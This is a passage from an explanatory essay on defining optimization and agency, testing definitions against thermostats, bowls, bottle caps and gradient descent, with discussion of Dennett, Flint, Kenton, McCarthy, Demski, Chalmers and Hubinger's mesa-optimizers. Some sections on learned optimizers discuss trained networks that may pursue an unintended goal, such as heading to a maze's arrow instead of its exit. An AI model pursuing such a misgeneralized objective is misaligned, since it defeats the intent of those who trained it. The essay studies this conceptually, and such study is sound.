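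Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system would not necessarily help, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the program may have been unsuited to the job. But since each network had learned its task, its numbers did determine what it would do with any given data. The experiment therefore shows only that this method failed to extract information the numbers contained.

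They accept that treating goals as real can be a useful heuristic, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use such measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. But they deny that the resulting number is a property of the system alone, because it describes how well the system fits a model that someone has chosen for it.

### Whether dependence on an observer does any harm

Dennett had already answered a version of this charge. He writes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is perfectly objective. He discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers, which raises the question of whether, from their point of view, we would have no beliefs or desires.

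Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They may still fail to see that countless other movements, even by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. In another example, a human hears a woman say on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and should buy some wine. The human predicts that two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. A Martian can make the same prediction only after calculating the path of every car that might hit theirs.

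The same reply applies to someone with the source code of a Go program. They can calculate each move without assuming a goal, but the goal still describes the program just as accurately. If they never noticed that the program wins from many different positions, they would have missed an objective fact about it.

This defence supports the claim that goals predict well, but it doesn't help to exclude the ball, which just as objectively reaches the bottom of the bowl from many starting points, whichever way someone pushes it. The test excluded the ball only by also requiring that no better description avoids talk of goals. Which description is better depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, so the test gives an engineer a different answer about a thermostat than it gives someone who has never opened one.

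The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a requirement that depends less on what the observer knows. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways in response to different sights and smells. He thinks it unlikely that any single physiological explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. If none does, the goal of finding food unifies facts that no mechanism does, even for someone who knows every mechanism.

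Bennett's "unity condition" excludes the ball, because one law of motion covers everything it does, and the marble in the funnel, because it always loses energy in the same way. An ordinary thermostat also seems to fail the condition, since a single switching rule covers all its responses to a cold room. But the condition would also exclude gradient descent and UCB, since each is a short rule applied repeatedly. It is therefore better at identifying flexible agents than at identifying optimization algorithms.

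People still disagree about how much a successful prediction proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining it, this is at least good evidence that the system is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. It also reports that simple patterns of motion are enough to make people see goals, so an impression of purpose may reveal more about the observer than about the system. But that impression is different from a measured improvement in prediction. A marble bouncing down a funnel may look determined to reach the cup, but assuming that it is doesn't help anyone predict where it will bounce next.

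Specifying the observer also removes much of the dependence. Orseau and colleagues fix the lists of rules and goals and their initial weights, so anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. Most sensible choices of weights would probably lead to the same conclusion about a stone or a Go program. The conclusion about a thermostat would vary with the weights, and this sensitivity is an objective fact about thermostats.

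Even with a fixed observer, the result depends on the conditions observed. In a week of unchanging weather, a heater stuck at constant power can hold a room at 20 °C, and the goal "keep the room at 20 °C" then predicts the temperature as well as it would with a working thermostat. The prediction fails only when the weather changes, but looking for a sensor would be enough to tell the two devices apart before then. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure and suggest that researchers who could reverse-engineer a neural network might identify its goals in a way that holds up when conditions change.

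## Feedback and changeable targets: what sets the thermostat apart

When the weather changes, a heater controlled by a thermostat behaves differently from one stuck at constant power, because the thermostat makes the heater's output depend on the temperature. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a device measures a result and responds by bringing it closer to a chosen value.

### A constant heater and a thermostat

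The room from the first section loses 100 watts per degree of difference from the outside air, so a constant 1,000-watt heater keeps it 10 degrees warmer than outside. The thermostat controls a 2,000-watt heater and has a set point of 20 °C.

| Outside | Room with constant heater | Room with thermostat | Time the thermostat's heater runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 25 °C | 20 °C | 25% |
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 50% |
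| 5 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 75% |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 100% |
| −5 °C | 5 °C | 15 °C | 100% |

Below 0 °C outside, the thermostat reaches its limit and both rooms drift with the weather.

Feedback also speeds up recovery. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and someone airs both rooms until they cool to 15 °C, then closes the windows. The thermostat's room returns to within half a degree of 20 °C in less than four minutes. The other room takes about 23 minutes, because its heater gives no extra heat when the room is cold.

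If nothing disturbs the rooms, the constant heater does better because its room settles at exactly 20 °C, while the thermostat's room keeps warming and cooling. A thermostat model in NetLogo, a program for building simulations, includes a delay before the heater's warmth reaches the thermometer. With a one-minute delay, our room would keep warming for a minute after it reached 20.5 °C and keep cooling for a minute after it fell to 19.5 °C, so it would swing between about 18.5 and 21.5 °C. The NetLogo model comes with a suggestion for a smarter controller that switches the heater early to allow for the delay.

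Some controllers adjust the heater's power smoothly, which makes the effect of feedback easy to calculate. Suppose the power is 1,000 watts plus K watts for each degree by which the sensor reads below 20 °C. Let w be the number of degrees by which it is warmer than 10 °C outside, and b the number of degrees by which the sensor reads too high. As long as the heater stays within its limits, the room settles d degrees above 20 °C, where

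d = (100 w − K b) / (100 + K)

If K is 0, the system is the constant heater. The room's temperature changes by as much as the outside temperature does, and the sensor has no effect. If K is 900, a one-degree change outside changes the room's temperature by only a tenth of a degree, but a one-degree error in the sensor changes it by nine-tenths. Feedback therefore varies in strength, and the stronger it is, the more the room's temperature depends on the sensor instead of the weather.

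A steady result in changing conditions doesn't prove that there is feedback of this kind. A well-stirred bucket of ice and water stays at 0 °C on a warm day because the incoming heat melts ice instead of warming the water, and on a frosty day because some of the water freezes and gives off heat. Until the ice or the water runs out, the bucket holds its temperature as well as a thermostat would, with no sensor. The ball in the bowl also comes to rest at the same point regardless of its mass or the amount of friction. A test that varies the conditions therefore excludes the constant heater but not the ball.

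### Moving the target

Alex Flint suggests a different property, retargetability, in *The ground of optimization*. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while it remains an optimizing system. For example, changing a few memory cells in a robot can make it take a vase to a different place. In general, no microscopic change will make a ball rolling into a valley roll somewhere else. Flint considers a tree an intermediate case. To give it leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once.

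This idea clearly applies to a thermostat, though Flint doesn't apply it to one. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 °C changes the target and leaves the rest of the device as it was. If a digital thermostat stores its set point as a binary number, 20 is 10100. Flipping the last digit gives 21, and flipping the second digit from the left gives 28.

Moving the ball's resting place requires reshaping or tilting the bowl. The bottle cap has no target to move. It keeps the water at whatever level it was when the bottle was closed, and no adjustment to the cap would bring the water to a different level.

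One commenter on retargetability observed that a thermostat is easier to retarget through its sensor than through its heater. If someone tampers with the sensor so that it reads two degrees too low, the room settles at 22 °C instead of 20 °C. A more powerful heater doesn't change the final temperature, because the heater runs less. At 10 °C outside, a 3,000-watt heater runs for a third of the time instead of half. The constant heater has no sensor to tamper with, but 20% more power makes its room two degrees warmer.

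The commenter wondered whether an agent's goal is at the last point in a chain of causes where a change still moves the target. But the causes in a thermostat form a loop, from the sensor to the switch, the heater, the air and back to the sensor, so no point is last until someone decides where the chain begins. The difference between sensor and heater also disappears in very cold weather. When it is −5 °C outside, a stronger heater does warm the room, and turning up the dial does nothing.

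The thermostat and the room affect each other, so one could also regard the room as optimizing the thermostat, an idea another commenter credits to John Wentworth. The share of time the heater runs also settles at a stable value, which is 50% when it is 10 °C outside. But that share changes if someone installs a stronger heater or better insulation, while the temperature stays at 20 °C, which is a reason to call the temperature the target.

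A system can be retargetable without feedback. If the constant heater has a power knob, turning it from 1,000 to 800 watts lowers the room's final temperature by two degrees, as easily as a thermostat's dial would. A definition could therefore require both properties, so that the target stays the same when the surroundings change but moves after a small change inside the system. Together, these requirements exclude the cap, the ball, the ice water and the heater with a knob.

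Outcome-based definitions don't exclude a steel ball on a tray with two electromagnets underneath and a switch that determines which one is on. The ball rolls to the active magnet even if someone nudges it or tips the tray a little, and flicking the switch sends it to the other magnet. This device has a changeable target but doesn't measure anything.

Requiring retargetability could also exclude systems that clearly optimize. Suppose a robot stores three copies of its goal and follows the version that at least two of them share. Flipping a single bit then cannot change its target. A robot with many more copies, like the tree with its many copies of DNA, would be even harder to retarget, but it would pursue its goal at least as reliably.

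### Is retargetability an outcome-based test?

An experimenter can see the result of the test from outside by comparing the temperature at which the room settles before and after the change. But the change must be small and made inside the system, so someone who watched a thermostat through summer and winter without adjusting it would never see its target move.

One small change that gives a system a new target is enough to show that it is retargetable, but to show that it isn't, we have to know its parts well enough to rule out every such change. We can be confident that the bowl isn't retargetable because we know it is just a piece of curved material. A sealed box that stays at 0 °C might contain ice water or a thermostat set to zero, and the easiest way to find out is to open it.

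Whether a system is retargetable also depends on where we draw its boundary. A bowl on a table isn't retargetable, but a bowl on a motorized stand with a tilt control is, if the stand counts as part of the system. Retargetability is therefore partly structural, because testing for it means using outcomes to find a small part of the system that determines the target for the rest.

### Reversing the heater

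Another way to test for goals is to change what a system's actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock minimizes the flow of water, but it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

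Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it has adapted its policy. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

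Further experiments reveal the mouse's goal. If the mouse gets the cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice has no effect on anything, it should stop adapting. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure for finding decisions and goals in a system. They prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions, including that any agents in the system always respond optimally. Another researcher pointed out that the theory leaves out learning, since its agents switch to the best policy as soon as something changes.

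Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so in our room, with 10 °C outside, it would respond to the cold by running the 2,000-watt cooler continuously, and the temperature would fall towards −10 °C. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

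Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

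A commenter on *Discovering Agents* objected that people usually think of an agent as a physical system, and that a system combined with its own creation is a highly counterintuitive object. A more serious problem for this comparison is that the paper's definition doesn't separate the thermostat from the cap or the bowl, whether or not the designers count as part of the system. The designers of bottle caps would also have made wider caps if bottles had wider necks, and a potter would have shaped a bowl differently to gather larger balls. So all three objects are parts of agents if the designers count, and none of them is an agent if the designers don't.

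The thermostat would be classified differently if it recorded whether the temperature rises or falls while the heater is on, and reversed its switching rule when the temperature moved the wrong way. It would then adapt to the reversed heater, though it might need only one more bit of memory.

The definition also excludes some optimization algorithms. Flint's square-root program contains a fixed formula for the slope of its function. If someone replaced the function but not the formula, the program would still converge on √2. A more general program that measured the slope of whatever function it received would adapt.

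Kenton and colleagues also don't see how Flint's idea of retargetability could identify the part of a system that makes decisions, because changing almost any part alters the probabilities of the outcomes. The thermostat provides a partial answer, since a stronger heater would switch on and off at a different rate but the room would still settle around the same temperature.

In the later *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They list several ways in which systems differ, including how many options they have, how much influence their actions have, and how quickly and effectively they adapt. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. MacDermott and colleagues place a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which can control only the heater's output.

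This account distinguishes robustness from retargetability, which are easy to confuse in a thermostat. A system's robustness depends on which changes in its environment it can adapt to, and its retargetability on which changes in its goal. A thermostat is highly retargetable because it responds correctly to any dial setting the heater can achieve. It isn't very robust, though, since it can't cope with a reversed heater.

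### McCarthy's case for a thermostat with beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to a simple thermostat. On his account, it has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. These beliefs come from observation, don't contradict one another and lead to actions that serve the goal. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs.

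McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe such beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. He chose the example because its simplicity makes clear what ascribing beliefs involves. But he thought ascribing beliefs was more useful for understanding thermostats in general. One thermostat may contain a bending metal strip and another an electronic sensor, so their mechanisms have less in common than the beliefs one can ascribe to them.

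McCarthy also described a fault in his own heating system. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs still gave him possible faults to check.

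The philosopher John Searle found the idea absurd. In a 1983 passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. He had asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy gave the same list of three. Searle mocks the claim without refuting it, and McCarthy had claimed less than the joke suggests. McCarthy wrote that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

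McCarthy's criteria exclude the bottle cap, since he preferred not to ascribe beliefs to objects that neither change nor act. The ball is harder to exclude, because one could say that it believes it is too far left whenever it is left of the middle, and that it acts on this belief by rolling right. But this belief would just be the ball's position, so it could never be wrong, whereas a thermostat can be wrong about the room's temperature, as it is when a candle warms its sensor. For cases where the thermometer might be faulty, McCarthy suggested ascribing separate beliefs about what the temperature is and what it should be.

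### Recent reasons for denying it agency

Several recent papers set conditions for agency that an ordinary thermostat doesn't meet. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because systems with different workings may behave alike. Their paper divides systems into three classes by how they process information:

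- Class I systems have no memory, and apart from random errors one could work out the input from the output.
- Class II systems can have memory and transform their input in ways that can't be undone, but always by the same rule.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done before.

Kagan and colleagues consider Class III necessary for agency, though not sufficient. They put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I, but also list "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the on/off type, as an example of Class II. Class II seems right for the thermostat described here, because you can't work out the exact temperature from whether the heater is on, and within the margin the thermostat has to remember the switch's last position. The thermostat's rule never changes, whichever of the two classes it belongs to.

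The paper also relies on intuition. Kagan and colleagues observe that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, and explain this by its inability to evaluate alternative possibilities. The explanation is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition. Requiring a system to evaluate alternatives is also no use for defining optimization, because gradient descent follows a fixed rule too.

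A second reason for denying the thermostat agency is that it doesn't deliberate. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to predict the results of alternative actions, and reliably take the best one. Suppose someone is deciding whether to walk to work. Exercise is worth 5 points, getting wet costs 10, and the chance of rain is 0.8. The expected value of walking is

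0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

so taking the bus is better if its expected value is higher than −3. A thermostat makes no such comparison. Adlam and colleagues cite a well-known classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who call it a "simple reflex agent" because it applies a fixed rule to what it currently senses.

Adlam and colleagues accept that different fields may need different concepts of agency, and they chose theirs because they were interested in human deliberation. They argue that in a complex environment no table of ready-made responses could replace a model, because the table would need an entry for every combination of circumstances. A thermostat's task is simple enough for a table with two entries, one for a cold room and one for a warm room, so a thermostat can do its job well without meeting their conditions for agency.

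In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) discusses AI assistants that must decide for themselves when to act. He argues that feedback explains how a system approaches a target it already has, but not how it determines which of several possible targets matters now. In his view, an agent needs perception, commitments, limits on what it may do, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters in the current situation. He doesn't mention thermostats, but an ordinary one would fail the last requirement because it has only one target at a time, and someone else chooses it.

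McCarthy could accept nearly all of this, since he never claimed that a thermostat learns, deliberates or chooses its own goals. The disagreement is mostly about how much a system must do before words such as "belief" and "agent" apply to it, and examining the thermostat more closely won't resolve that.

There is less disagreement about what the thermostat contains. It has a sensor and a set point that someone can change without rebuilding anything else. It adjusts its output to the temperature, but it wouldn't adjust its rule if the heater worked differently. It also doesn't search. It can switch the heater on or off, but it doesn't compare how each option would affect the room, because its designer already knew that a cold room needs heat.

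## Defining optimizers by internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A planning program that predicts where each plan would lead and picks the best one is an optimizer by this definition. So is the process that trains a neural network, because it searches through possible values for the network's parameters.

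### Optimized or optimizing

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, however good or bad its results are. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the bottle cap, which keeps water in but runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. Most neural networks that classify images are also optimized without being optimizers. Training optimized them to make few mistakes, but in general they don't search for anything when they classify an image. Filan's liver is no longer a counterexample either, because it doesn't compare ways of making its owner richer, even though evolution may have optimized it.

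Training may sometimes produce a network that does search, which is the case that worried Filan in 2018. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They distinguish the objective inside the network from the *behavioural* objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, but it may just assign 1 to whatever bricks do and 0 to anything else.

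The bottle cap fails both parts of the definition, since it neither searches nor represents an objective. The ball in the bowl seems to fail both too, because it rolls along a single path without comparing alternatives, and the bowl doesn't seem to contain a description of any goal. The thermostat comes closer, because the difference between its reading and its set point could serve as a score, but it doesn't search.

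On his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger about the thermostat. Hubinger called it "a little bit of an edge case", because he wasn't sure that anything so simple had even a behavioural objective. He then agreed that it was probably a good example of a system with a behavioural objective and no inner one.

### Selection and control

Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example, thought the 2019 definition covered only one of two kinds of optimization. In *Selection vs Control*, he describes a selection process as one that can try options, get feedback on each and output the best one it finds. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate answer and checks how good it is. Bad candidates do no harm, because only the final output matters.

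A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt. It gets no information about what would have happened on another path. Each move contributes to the result and affects which moves are possible later.

The thermostat is a controller because it can't heat the room for an hour, see the result, and then go back and try the same hour without heat. Demski places it above the bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or means of acting, and below plants, which he compares to very complex thermostats with no target stored in any one place. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but he suspects it steers by formula. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many possible continuations. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before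 the level of the chess program. He doubts that a definition meant for AI safety should leave out controllers, since a controller without any search might also pursue the wrong goal powerfully.

The distinction also explains some of the trouble with optimization power. A selection process has an explicit list of options to compare its output with. A controller has no such list, so someone has to imagine the alternatives, as we did when we replaced the thermostat with a coin toss.

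One commenter on Demski's essay, who designs control systems, objected to treating control as a fallback for when search takes too much computation. In the commenter's example, a hot tub is at 60 °F and should be at 102 °F, and no sequence of turning the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. The commenter argued that search is for problems where we can't tell whether a step takes us closer to the goal. Demski replied that search also needs a good model of the situation, and that it works best in games like chess, where we know the rules perfectly.

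Demski looked for an exact boundary between selection and control, but found exceptions to each one he tried. He couldn't define selection by perfect feedback, because many training algorithms select using only rough estimates of how good an option is, and a thermostat with a perfect sensor would still be a controller. He also couldn't define it by whether earlier choices leave later options unchanged. That is true of a row of slot machines, but Demski considers choosing among them a control problem because every pull wins or loses real money. His best candidate was whether only the end result matters, but he considers natural selection a clear case of selection, and it never stops to deliver an end result. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

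### Two heaters with the same results

Suppose an engineer replaces the thermostat with a controller that searches. Every minute, it uses the energy balance from the first section to predict the temperature a minute later with the 2,000-watt heater on and with it off. It chooses the setting whose prediction is closer to 20 °C. If it is 10 °C outside and 20.4 °C inside, the predictions are 21.36 °C with the heater on and 19.36 °C with it off, so the controller turns it off. This controller compares options by an objective it represents, so it is a very small optimizer under the 2019 definition.

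A second engineer notices that the comparison favours "on" exactly when the midpoint of the two predictions is below 20 °C. With the figures for this room, that happens when

T < (190 − T_out) / 9

The threshold is 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside and 21 °C when it is 1 °C outside. The second engineer builds a device that measures the indoor and outdoor temperatures once a minute and applies this formula. It makes no predictions and compares no options, so it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition. But the two devices switch the heater at the same moments in any weather.

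An outcome-based definition uses only a list of conditions and what happens under each, so it must classify two systems the same way if they match on the whole list, however different they are inside. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes two such machines. One outputs 0 for every number it receives, while the other laboriously tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the result.

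The natural reply is that both heaters should get the same verdict if we care about outcomes, since they keep people equally warm. One of Hubinger's co-authors accepted part of this in a response to Demski. He wrote that a distinction based purely on behaviour would be good to have, because a system's behaviour causes the damage, but that he and his co-authors on the 2019 paper hadn't been able to find one.

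Hubinger's main argument for looking inside a network is that tests never cover every situation. He imagines training a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then putting it in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. The network might go to the exit, go to the arrow or get lost. Networks of all three types could have behaved identically in training. Similarly, a network that searches may behave the same as one that relies on rules of thumb until conditions change.

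This is a good reason to inspect a network, but it doesn't refute outcome-based definitions. Their defenders can say that the list of conditions should have included the larger mazes, and that inspection helps predict what would happen in them. The two heaters are a clearer case because they behave the same in all weather and differ only in how they respond to changes to their internals. If the owner decides that being too hot is twice as bad as being too cold, the first device needs only one change to its objective, but someone has to derive a new formula for the second. Whether that difference should decide what counts as an optimizer depends on what the word is for. The difference matters much more to someone who expects to modify the device than to someone who only lives in the room.

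Hubinger also defines optimizers by internal search because he wants to estimate how often training will produce them. When several networks would perform equally well in training, the training method's biases, such as a bias toward simple algorithms, determine which one emerges. To judge whether those biases favour search, we need to know what search looks like inside a network and how simple it is, which a purely behavioural definition doesn't provide.

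### A ball in syrup

The structural definition distinguishes the two heaters easily, but the bowl is a harder test. Let V(x) be the ball's energy due to height. In thick syrup, friction is so strong that we can ignore the ball's inertia, and its equation of motion becomes

dx/dt = −(1/c) dV/dx

The ball moves in the direction that lowers V, faster where the slope is steeper. Over a short time Δt, its new position is approximately

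new x = x − (Δt/c) × slope of V

This is gradient descent with a step size of Δt/c. For example, suppose c is 10 kilograms per second and V is ½kx², with k at 2 newtons per metre. Each step of a program with a step size of 0.01 then corresponds to a tenth of a second of the ball's motion. If both start at 5 centimetres, the program reaches 2.47 centimetres after 35 steps and the ball reaches 2.48 centimetres after 3.5 seconds. Smaller steps would bring the two positions even closer.

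Filan accepts gradient ascent because he can tell from the procedure that each step improves the objective. We can tell the same about the ball from its equation:

dV/dt = −(1/c) (dV/dx)²

The right-hand side is never positive, so V falls until the ball reaches a point where the slope is zero. Descending V is the same as ascending −V, so Filan's reason for including the program applies equally to the ball.

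Gradient descent may not even be a search. In the comments on *Optimisation*, an essay that separates behaviour *selected* for an outcome from behaviour guided by predictions, one reader points out that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and neither accepts nor rejects anything. Another replies that it selects among all possible small steps, judging each by the local slope. But that description also fits the ball in the bowl, which could be said to select the steepest of all the directions open to it.

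### Representation, evaluation and use

Unlike the ball, the program stores its guess and its formula as numbers that stand for something. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three criteria for when a part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property. The bowl fails the third criterion because the slope under the ball is the steepness of the bowl, so it can't be wrong about it. But a programmer can mistype the formula for the slope, and the program will then settle somewhere other than the lowest point of the intended function.

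The thermostat also meets the criteria for representation, because a candle can make its sensor misrepresent the room's temperature. Representation therefore distinguishes the program from the ball but not from the thermostat.

The 2019 definition also requires the system to represent the objective function itself. Flint's square-root program has only a formula for the slope and never calculates the function's value. We could recover the function from its slope, apart from a constant, but we could recover the ball's energy from the forces on it in the same way.

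Another possible difference is separate evaluation, in which a system produces a candidate and scores it before deciding what to do with it. Simulated annealing and the heater that compares two predictions both do this. The ball doesn't, but neither does Flint's program, which moves each guess without scoring it.

| System | Has a representation that could be wrong | Scores options before choosing |
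|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Ball in syrup | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Gradient descent with a slope formula | Yes | No |
| Heater that compares predictions | Yes | Yes |

If we require only representation, the thermostat counts as an optimizer. If we also require scoring, this kind of gradient descent doesn't count, though Filan took gradient ascent as a clear case. Demski's distinction can separate the two middle rows. The program's early guesses are harmless and only its last one matters, while every decision the thermostat makes heats or cools a real room. But that difference depends on how someone uses the program's result, and someone could also use only the final position of a ball.

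People have built devices that work like this. To find the best site for a warehouse serving three villages, one can drill a hole through a map at each village, pass a string through each hole, and tie the three strings together above the map. Below the map, each string holds a weight proportional to the load its village receives. Moving the knot a centimetre further from a hole lifts that string's weight by a centimetre, so the energy of the weights rises and falls with the total of load times distance. When released, the knot settles near the point where that total is smallest, unless friction stops it early, for the same reason that the ball reaches the bottom of the bowl.

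Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, mention a similar modern method, quantum annealing, whose basic operation is to relax to the state of lowest energy. In their view, computing means using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract calculation. Someone or something has to encode the problem in the system's physical state and decode the answer afterwards. Without those steps, they write, "there is simply a physical system undergoing evolution". The strings and weights therefore compute when a planner reads the warehouse's position off the map. If a draught moves the knot when no one is using the map, the knot settles again without computing anything.

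Horsman and colleagues insist that this doesn't make computation subjective. It is a matter of fact whether a student is entering a problem into a calculator and reading the answer. The user needn't be human or conscious, and an AI could use the calculator too.

If optimization also requires a user, a ball in a soup bowl doesn't optimize, but the same ball does if an engineer has shaped the bowl to match a cost function and reads off where the ball stops. That seems sensible for computing, but as a definition of optimization it would have the same drawback as Bedau's requirement of value, because it would classify two physically identical bowls differently. It could still be applied to a trained controller without a human user, since one part of the network might use the result of a search in another part. But then we would have to recognize encoding and decoding among millions of numbers.

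### Does a rock run gradient descent?

The 2019 definition depends on which algorithm a system is physically running, and philosophers have long disagreed about what settles that. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system runs every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. As Chalmers explains the argument, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it. To interpret the rock as a machine that alternates between states A and B, we can watch it for seven minutes, label its conditions in the odd-numbered minutes A, and label the rest B. If we instead labeled its successive conditions 1, 1.004, 1.008 and so on, the rock would count as searching for the square root of two by gradient descent, and so would any bottle cap labeled the same way.

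Chalmers replies that such labels record only what happened during those minutes. To run a program, a system must also behave correctly in states that didn't come up. The square-root program recovers if someone overwrites its guess with 3. No condition of the rock corresponds to a guess of 3, and nothing guarantees that the correct next guess would follow one.

He then shows that this reply is too weak. For machines without input, any object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial can satisfy the extra requirement. For machines with input, the object also needs the right outputs and a memory of everything it has received. The machine that always outputs 0 would then count as testing for primes if it recorded its inputs and had a dial. Likewise, the heater with the formula would count as running the other heater's search if it logged its readings and had a spare dial. The structural definition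 would then amount to an outcome-based one with a small added requirement to keep records.

Chalmers therefore requires a system's parts to match the program's parts. Each part must occupy its own region and affect the others as the program specifies. The searching heater has separate places for its two predictions, and overwriting one of them can change its decision. The heater with the formula has no such places, whether or not it keeps a log. Chalmers admits that some false cases remain possible in principle, but in a false case with three parts, each part would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. He also grants that the rule about separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory.

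In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, arguing that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of a program's run. A trace isn't enough to decide whether a system optimizes, because anyone who worries about a trained controller wants to know what it would do with inputs it hasn't yet received, and a trace doesn't show that.

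Chalmers's reply deals with the rock but not with the ball in syrup. Moving the ball changes the current guess, and the ball then continues as gradient descent would from there. Thinning the syrup changes the step size, and reshaping the bowl changes the function. We can change each of these without altering the other two. Chalmers wrote about machines with discrete steps and left open whether such machines capture continuous processes, but the ball seems to run gradient descent about as much as a computer does. If the ball still isn't an optimizer, then running gradient descent isn't enough to make something an optimizer.

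This problem arises in practice with neural networks. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system runs an algorithm if changes to the system have the effects that the algorithm predicts, given a translation between the two. They describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. Its method can be described as a simple circuit that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No group of the network's units corresponds to a single step of this circuit, and the steps appear only after a rotation of the network's internal coordinates.

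A rotation is a modest way to map a network to an algorithm, but the definition needs a rule for which maps to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. An image classifier would then contain every search algorithm. Most researchers avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, but Sutter and colleagues point out that nothing in the definition justifies this limit. The definition therefore also requires a choice of description, which caused trouble for many outcome-based definitions.

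Even readable code can have misleading labels. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program that finds the shortest path by using a function called "my_maximizer" to minimize a variable called "my_utility", which holds the path's length. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one its labels suggest, so we have to work out what the parts do together before we can say what objective they represent.

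### Attempts since 2019

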